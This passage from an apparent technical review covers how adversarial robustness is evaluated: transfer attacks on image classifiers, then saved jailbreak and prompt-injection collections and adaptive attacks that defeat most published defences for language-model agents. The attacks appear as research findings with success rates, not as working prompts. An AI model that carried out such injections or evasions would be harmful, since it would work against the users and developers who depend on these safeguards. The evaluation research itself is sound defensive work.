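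Many real systems also give an attacker little information. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. The top layers block attacks made at scale, such as repeated querying, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system doesn't respond instantly, so a spammer may not learn which action led to detection, or that machine learning was involved.

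Their third case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries doesn't measure the time people spend. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure all the resources an attack requires. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

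*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see these systems' gradients and have no ordinary way to query them. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

All this is a good reason to test against attackers with limited knowledge, but a weaker reason to trust a fixed adversarial set, because whoever makes the set still computes gradients, just on a different model. The phishers in the case study apparently didn't compute gradients, and no perturbation budget limited what they changed. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that real attackers may be computing gradients, even if no one can prove it yet.

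### PubDef

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, make a narrower argument that does apply to transferred images. Their attacker downloads a public model for the same task, runs a known attack on it and sends the results to the target. This takes little effort, and keeping the weights secret or limiting queries doesn't prevent it. The paper assumes that the attacker can't train their own network and can't query the target many times. The second assumption suits tasks such as authentication, where a failed attempt gets the attacker caught.

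This attacker has a finite list of strategies, each a pair of one source model and one attack algorithm. PubDef trains a model on examples from such pairs:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{i}\pi_i\,L(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv},i}),y)\Big]$$

Here x_adv,i is the version of image x made with pair i, and π_i is the weight given to that pair. PubDef is adversarial training on fixed adversarial sets. Ordinary adversarial training has to keep recomputing its perturbed images because they depend on the parameters θ. PubDef's images depend only on other models, so Sitawarin and colleagues made them once and saved them.

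A small trial shows the benefit of training one model on adversarial examples from several sources. Four defended models were each trained against PGD examples from a different public model. A defender who switches between these four defended models at random, in the best possible proportions, can guarantee an average accuracy of only 73.0%. A single model trained on all four sets of examples scored at least 90.4% on each.

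The final version uses PGD examples from four source models: one trained ordinarily, one adversarially trained for ℓ∞ changes, one adversarially trained for ℓ2 changes, and one trained against natural corruptions such as noise and blur. For CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) and ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues left out the ℓ2 model because they found few public models of that kind.

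PubDef was tested against 264 attacks, each pairing one of 24 public source models, half of them robustly trained, with one of 11 attack algorithms. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on the most damaging of the 264 resulting test sets. The adversarially trained models are the best that RobustBench listed with the same architecture as PubDef.

| Dataset | Model | Clean images | Most damaging set |
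|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Undefended | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| ImageNet | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

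PubDef is clearly the best of the three against this attacker, and it loses little clean accuracy. However, its accuracy is 0% against a direct PGD attack with enough steps. Sitawarin and colleagues expected this and recommend PubDef only where the weights can stay secret.

Attackers who cannot see the model can still attack it by querying it. With 1,000 queries, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, while the adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. Sitawarin and colleagues then added random noise to each query, an existing defence against such attacks. With the larger of two noise levels, PubDef scored 79.8% and the adversarially trained model 78.9%. The same noise raised an undefended model's score from 0.2% to 66.2%, so most of PubDef's robustness to this attack came from the noise. An attacker who knows about the noise can average some of it out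 by repeating queries, though this takes more queries.

Sitawarin and colleagues also warn that a determined attacker with enough money could train a private source model and perhaps get around the defence. None of their 24 source models was a PubDef model, although the method and code are public. An attacker who followed the method would have a source model much more like the target than any of the 24.

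### What an outsider can still do

Carlini and colleagues object to any test that relies on the attacker not knowing about the defence. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its whole design is public. A designer may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A model's weights don't fit this description well, because replacing them means retraining, and the new model may well share many of the old one's weaknesses, as the two copies of Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 classifier did.

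Athalye and Carlini add that even a black-box attacker may know a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters. In their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box attacks too.

An attacker who cannot see the model but knows what type of defence to expect can imitate that defence. Wang and colleagues got past eight image purifiers using adversarial examples computed through a ninth. They didn't need to know which purifier the target used, and each image took 2.3 minutes to make. They point out that secretly switching between similar defences would therefore add little protection.

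They also tested a system that answers questions about pictures using a language model and an image encoder, the network that turns a picture into numbers. They kept the language model fixed and compared the widely used CLIP encoder with three adversarially trained encoders, using questions that every version had answered correctly. The table gives the share of answers that became wrong at a budget of 4/255.

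| Target encoder | Images from undefended CLIP | Images from the best other robust encoder | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 0.0% | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| TeCoA | 0.6% | 7.0% | 13.8% |
| SimCLIP | 0.0% | 11.6% | 12.8% |

An outsider with a different robust encoder could do between half and nine tenths as much damage to these systems as a direct attack. A tester who had only the images made with CLIP would wrongly conclude that outsiders could do almost no damage.

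An attacker who can query the system doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how someone could run much the same search as a gradient-based attack by trying random changes and keeping the best. It is less certain how well this works on deployed systems. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but common testing mistakes inflate these figures, and such attacks are less effective against real cloud services.

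Even an attacker who has only undefended models can do better than plain FGSM or PGD. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that defended models base their decisions on different parts of an image than undefended models do. They therefore looked for perturbations that would still work if the image moved by a few pixels, so that the result would depend less on the exact regions the source model uses. Averaging the gradient over hundreds of shifted copies would be slow. But a convolutional network responds in nearly the same way to an image and a slightly shifted copy, so they could compute one gradient and blur it:

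$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

W is a small grid of weights, largest at the centre, and the asterisk means that each gradient entry becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The best version of the attack fooled eight ImageNet defences, including the denoiser from 2017, 82% of the time on average.

A better attack algorithm helps much less against adversarially trained networks. Wang and colleagues used an undefended ResNet-50 to run six attacks designed to transfer well. None of them fooled the robust ResNet-50 on more than 2.2% of photographs, far below the rate for PGD run directly on the robust model. The choice of source model matters more than the algorithm for targets like this one.

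### Nine attacks on 181 models

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025) has the largest comparison of defended and undefended sources. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as sources and the other 163 as targets. The targets were 66 defended and 12 undefended models for CIFAR-10, and 17 defended and 68 undefended models for ImageNet. All the defended models came from RobustBench, and the perturbation budgets were the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

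Using every defended model as a source would have taken too much computing time, so Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended models for each dataset by their accuracy under direct AutoAttack and used only the least robust, the median and the most robust. The table shows how many percentage points each type of source added to the targets' average error on clean images. "Average" is the mean over the nine attacks, and "strongest" is the most damaging attack for that source.

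| Targets | Attack | Undefended sources | Least robust defended source | Median defended source | Most robust defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, defended | Average | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | Strongest | 4.61 | 11.72 | 17.19 | 15.56 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | Average | 71.43 | 14.72 | 20.85 | 22.23 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | Strongest | 92.45 | 46.02 | 85.91 | 89.50 |
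| ImageNet, defended | Average | 1.70 | 3.41 | 4.22 | 4.38 |
| ImageNet, defended | Strongest | 3.67 | 6.28 | 8.07 | 8.15 |
| ImageNet, undefended | Average | 33.21 | 5.36 | 8.16 | 7.75 |
| ImageNet, undefended | Strongest | 46.87 | 22.16 | 30.76 | 31.93 |

Attacks generated on undefended source models greatly reduced the accuracy of undefended targets but had little effect on defended ones. On CIFAR-10, the defended models' accuracy averaged 87.7% on clean images and 83.1% under the strongest attack from undefended sources. Attacks from the median defended source lowered it to 70.5%, a drop 3.73 times as large. On ImageNet, the strongest attack from a defended source did a little over twice the damage of the strongest from an undefended source.

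Accuracy on a fixed set made from an undefended model can therefore overstate robustness even against attackers who never see the target's weights or query it. Fenaux and colleagues write that earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended source models. The bias affects standard attacks too. With AutoAttack, images from the undefended sources added only 1.6 points of error to the defended CIFAR-10 models, while images from the median defended source added 12.8. The 12.8 figure may be too low if AutoAttack's default setting left many clean images in the set.

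Not every attack followed the pattern. BIA and SSAH, two of the weakest, fooled defended ImageNet models slightly more often from undefended sources than from defended ones. LGV was the best at fooling undefended models from a defended source. It continues to train the source model at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this makes the source less robust. That would explain why LGV fooled defended CIFAR-10 models less often than several other attacks from the same sources.

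Among the defended sources, robustness was a poor predictor of how well the perturbations transferred. Fenaux and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by dividing 68 defended models into ten groups, from least to most robust, and picking one at random from each. They ran all nine attacks on each of the ten models and tried the results on the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the source's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten sources, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, but the test could also have missed a moderate real effect. One sign of such an effect is that the least robust source in the table did the least damage on average.

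Awad and colleagues agree that defended sources work best against defended targets, but they found that defended sources also work better against undefended ones. In their ImageNet tests at 16/255, undefended targets had 32.9% accuracy on images from undefended sources and 26.6% on images from defended sources. Their budget was four times as large, they used a different attack, and they had trained their defended models to resist changes of only 2/255, any of which might explain the disagreement.

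### What secrecy about the defence is worth

An oblivious attacker uses an undefended source model because they don't know about the defence. Fenaux and colleagues worked out what a defender gains by keeping the defence secret. In their game, the defender deploys either a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses an attack and a type of source model. The attacker knows the defender's choice in one version of the game and has to guess it in the other.

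On CIFAR-10, secrecy doesn't help the defender. The defender's best choice is always a defended model, and the attacker can work this out and use a defended source model. On ImageNet, a defender who secretly deploys an undefended model about 12% of the time lowers the attacker's success by 0.18 percentage points. If the attacker has to use one particular attack, secrecy helps in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points.

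An attacker who wrongly assumes that there is no defence loses far more than this, about 12.6 points on CIFAR-10. A test that uses only undefended sources assumes that the attacker makes this mistake. That would be reasonable for a careless attacker, but most of the apparent protection disappears once the attacker guesses that a defence might exist.

### A fair transfer test

A fair test needs several source models, and some of them must have defences similar to the target's. These should be other adversarially trained models if the target is adversarially trained, or complete systems with a similar component if the target uses a purifier or another added component. In the second case, the sources should ideally include a copy of the defence that the tester has trained separately. Using only the most robust model on a leaderboard isn't enough, because in Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests,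 the least robust of the three defended sources did the most damage for four of the nine attacks.

If a defence was trained on transferred images, the test should include images from types of source model not used in that training. Sitawarin and colleagues trained PubDef for CIFAR-10 with one type left out at a time. Accuracy on the most damaging set fell from 88.6% to 56.9% without the corruption-trained source, and to 60.1% without the ℓ2 source. The most damaging images always came from the type left out of training, so a test that also left it out would have missed the weakness.

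Several attack algorithms are worth running on each source model, including plain PGD, which did surprisingly well in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests. The perturbation budget should match the threat being assessed. Wang and colleagues found that the best transfer attack from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled other undefended networks on 71.9% of images at a budget of 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255, so success at a large budget is weak evidence of success at a small one.

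The tester should then combine the sets image by image, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies every adversarial version of it correctly. PubDef's 88.6% is its accuracy on the single most damaging set, so its combined score could be lower.

An attacker with a single attempt can't know which of many saved versions of an image will fool the model, so the score on the most damaging set is more accurate for that attacker. The combined score applies to an attacker who can try several times or has a good way of choosing a version. Reporting both scores takes no extra computation once the tester has the results for each image.

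Testers have the model's weights, so they can measure how much keeping those weights secret protects it from outside attackers. Wang and colleagues divide the success rate of a transfer attack by that of a direct attack on the same target. For the robust ResNet-50, the best transferred PGD images reached 23% of the direct attack's success rate. For the question-answering system with the SimCLIP encoder, the figure was 91%, so hiding its weights would offer almost no protection from an attacker with the right source model.

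## Fixed collections of attacks on language models

Researchers also test language models on saved attacks. They alter sentences or write hostile prompts that fool some models, save the text, and run other models on it. In the older collections, the models classify sentences, so researchers can measure accuracy as they do for images. The newer collections mostly contain attacks on chatbots and AI agents. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that the model reads while working for a user. For both, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

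Some collections are large. *SoK* (2025) presents a public dataset of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, and *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes a security test built from 194,331 crowdsourced attacks.

### Altered sentences in AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE is the closest text equivalent of a saved set of perturbed images. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built it from five tasks in GLUE, a standard test of English comprehension. One task is to judge whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, and another is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

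The source models were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa networks, all trained on these tasks. The set uses 14 attack methods. Some replace words with synonyms or typos, some rephrase the sentence or add distracting text, and the rest use examples that people wrote or designed.

Many automatically altered sentences were unusable, so Wang, Xu and colleagues filtered them in two stages. First, a program kept only sentences that fooled all three source models and stayed close to the original. For attacks on single words, that meant changing at most 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining sentence, and it stayed in the set if at least four of them gave it the same label as the original.

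Only about a tenth of the sentences survived. The program removed 60% to 80% of them because they didn't fool all the source models or had too many changed words. People then rejected at least half of the sentences they read, 30% to 40% because the readers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the correct label had changed. The paper's abstract attributes the whole loss to changed meanings and confused readers, leaving out the sentences the program removed.

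Scores on the unfiltered sentences would make models look less robust than they are. If altering 100 sentences changes the correct label of 30, a model that labels all 100 correctly scores only 70% against the original labels.

The filtering corrects the labels but introduces another error in the same direction. AdvGLUE keeps only sentences that fooled the source models, so scores on it are not an upper bound on robust accuracy for GLUE as a whole. A larger version of BERT scored 85.8 on GLUE but 33.7 on AdvGLUE, where it did worse than random guessing on every task. Selecting sentences that fool a closely related model can easily produce such a result. But ELECTRA, which was not a source model, also fell, from 93.2 to 41.7, below the large RoBERTa's 50.2, so the sentences expose weaknesses that different models share.

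AdvGLUE also includes scores for models retrained to be more robust. One method, SMART, raised RoBERTa's score from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3. RoBERTa's gain is uncertain evidence of robustness, because nobody generated the automatic attacks against the retrained models.

### How text differs from images

AdvGLUE's 15% limit on changed words is a kind of perturbation budget, which attacks on chatbots rarely have. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers almost always let the attacker write anything and have no common rule for which inputs count as attacks. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage may get harmful output, but this reveals no meaningful new weakness.

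Success is also harder to measure than it is for image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong. Someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and researchers usually give this job to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such graders with 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only answers that another automated grader had already called harmful, so the four graders would probably do better on a sample that included plain refusals. But the answers a grader calls harmful are the ones counted in a reported success rate. Grading errors inflate that rate most for attacks that try thousands of variants of a request, because each extra answer is another chance for the grader to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one.

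A defence can also share the grader's mistakes. Rando and colleagues give the extreme case of a defence that uses the grader as a filter and blocks every answer the grader would label harmful. This defence would score perfectly even if the grader missed many harmful answers.

Grading is more reliable when the attacker wants a definite action, such as sending an email. In *ASPI* (2026), human and automated graders agreed closely on whether an agent had carried out an attack, with a kappa of 0.905, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

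Published attacks can also enter training data, so a developer can unintentionally train a detector on its test set. According to *Gate AI* (2026), well-known prompt-injection datasets almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of modern detectors.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares how well safety filters classify published prompts and new, unpublished ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter on the published prompts, dropped from 91.0% accuracy on those to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by only 6.5 points. Either training on the published prompts or learning the typical style of such prompts would explain the larger drop. All the filters did worse on the new prompts, so those may also have been harder.

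A defence can recognise an old attack and still fail to stop a slightly different one. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises public collections for repeating outdated templates that many defences can now detect. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), the most effective known jailbreak prompts succeeded 47.7% of the time against a version of GPT-3.5, but copies with a tenth of their words changed succeeded 85.7% of the time.

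Keeping the test set private reduces this problem. AdvGLUE published about a tenth of its examples and kept the rest on a server, where researchers upload their models for testing.

### What remains of the upper bound

Accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial images is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Similarly, the success rate of a fixed collection of attacks on a language model is a lower bound on the success rate of the best allowed attacks. But without an agreed budget, researchers have no agreed set of allowed attacks. If attackers may use any text, the best attacks may succeed close to 100% of the time against any useful model.

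The bound also holds only if the grader is correct. If some reported successes are false, the reported rate may be higher than the true maximum. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. If a grader reports 40% success and half of those successes are real, the saved attacks succeeded at least 20% of the time. Successes the grader missed would only raise that figure.

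Language models often give different answers to the same prompt. The bound still holds for each attack's probability of success, but a tester has to estimate that probability from repeated runs.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025, later at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections to see how much saved attacks had missed. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model on known attacks, some screen text with a detector, and two use a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, using saved attacks or weak automated ones.

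For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the type of adaptive attack they thought most likely to work. They used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients and a contest for human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the team checked by hand that the attacks hadn't merely exploited the scoring.

The table gives their results for prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which AI agents handle tasks such as email and travel. Each cell shows the success rate of AgentDojo's saved attack template, followed by that of the adaptive search. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection.

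| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
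| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

The saved template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. A designer who used it to test a defence on this model would therefore have reported an attack success rate of 0%, even if the defence did nothing. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks against the same undefended model.

PIGuard, a detector, was the most robust defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro and MetaSecAlign, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON works and 95% of the time with them. GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model overall. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search would break it too, but they didn't run one.

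They also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack would have failed on most of the chosen tasks. These defences suit only a limited range of work, because an agent often has to read such text before it can decide what to do.

The adaptive search also missed weaknesses. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the contest also covered, it succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded on every combination. More than 500 people took part in the contest, so this compares one automated search with the combined efforts of many attackers.

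Later studies also found that saved attacks understate weaknesses, though some defences withstood adaptive attacks too. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker that was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences blocked all or nearly all of the saved attacks, but only Progent, which restricts what an agent may do, also blocked nearly all of the adaptive ones. PIGuard, for example, blocked every saved attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones.

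In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter works best when the designer knows exactly what must stay secret.

A failed adaptive attack can be as uninformative as a gradient attack on a model with masked gradients. *RAISED* (2026) introduces a defence against prompt injection and tests it with an existing adaptive attack, but the attack almost never received a signal it could use to improve. The paper concludes that the attack's failure is not evidence of robustness and limits its claims to saved attacks.

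### Fifteen rounds instead of one

The search by Nasr and colleagues could make up to 800 attempts on each task, so its advantage over a saved template might come partly from the extra attempts. A benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning helps separate this effect from that of adaptation.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) set language models against each other in 21 scenarios, such as assessing a supplier or answering support tickets. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests altogether. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The defender had no memory of previous rounds.

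In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the contests ended. In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues give a slightly different 15-round range, 8.3% to 19.0%.

In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see this history succeeded in none. Repetition alone therefore can't explain the difference, at least in these scenarios.

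The grading rule also affected the results. Jain and colleagues mostly used fixed rules, such as checking whether a forbidden code appeared in a particular part of the answer. They counted 108 successes in the 945 contests under their main rules, and 152 in the same answers under a broader rule that also counted protected text inside refusals and quotations.

Jain and colleagues then saved the attack sequences from 62 successful contests and replayed each one three times against every model. The table shows how often the replays succeeded.

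| Attacks saved from contests against | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Overall, 67.2% of replays succeeded on the original target and 11.8% on a different one. As with images, the result depends heavily on which model the attacks came from. A tester who had only the attacks saved from Gemini would find almost no weakness in the other two models, while those saved from GPT-5.4 worked just as well on Gemini. The first two rows are rough estimates because each uses only 12 sequences.

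When attackers can write anything, the number of attempts partly replaces a perturbation budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% with the largest number of queries tested. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had.

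### What fixed collections are good for

Saved attacks can be a demanding test if their makers choose the ones most likely to work on other models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) ran four jailbreak methods on four small open models and kept the prompts that worked on the most models. The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

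The prompts with the highest success rate gave clearly different scores for 71% of the possible pairs of models. A second selection, which took the best prompts for each harmful request in turn, had a lower success rate (73.3%) but was better for comparing models, giving clearly different scores for 84% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues chose a fixed set because the computationally demanding attacks have to run only once, and every model is then tested on the same prompts. Results from fresh attacks are harder to compare, since small changes in settings or computing time can greatly change them. If the prompts leak into training data, the set's makers can easily replace them by running the same procedure again. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences that work on one collection often fail on others, so researchers still need several.

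A fixed collection is particularly useful for checking whether a new version of a system is worse than the old one. If the old version resisted an attack and the new one doesn't, the developer has found a specific fault to investigate. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports, for example, that the detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 did much worse than its predecessor on some types of attack, although it scored better on standard benchmarks. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update their hosted models without announcing it, and rerunning a saved set can help outsiders notice the change.

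These checks need repeated runs. Jain and colleagues measured a success rate close to two-thirds on original targets. If every saved attack had a two-thirds chance of succeeding on a vulnerable model, a single run would miss a third of the weaknesses and three runs would miss about 4%. Some attacks succeed much less often, so catching them takes more runs.
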